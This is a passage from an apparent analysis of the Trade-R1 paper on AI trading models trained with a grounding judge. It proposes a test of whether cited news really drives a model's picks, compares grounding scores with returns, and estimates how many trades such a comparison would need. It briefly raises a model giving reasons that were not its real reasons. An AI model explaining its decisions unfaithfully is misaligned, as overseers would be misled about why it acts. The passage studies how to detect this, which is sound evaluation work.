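A trading model's designer could check for this by removing the news the model cited and asking it to choose again. If it still picks the same shares, the news probably wasn't the reason.

Checking the judge's standards still requires results. If well-argued trades earn no more than badly argued ones over a long period, the judge is measuring something other than good trading. *Trade-R1* provides little evidence that better-argued trades earn more. In China, the versions that scored 0.44 and 0.97 for grounding earned almost the same. In the US, the version with the fixed bonus scored higher for grounding than the one trained on returns alone (0.76 against 0.66) but earned slightly less.

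Four months is too short to show whether well-argued trades earn more. Suppose they earn half a point more over ten days, and the result of a single trade has a standard deviation of 8 points. The designer would need about 2,000 independent trades of each kind before the expected difference was twice its standard error, and many more if the trades' results were correlated. She could test a judge much faster in a card game or a simulator, where she can calculate the expected value of each choice and compare the judge's marks with it.
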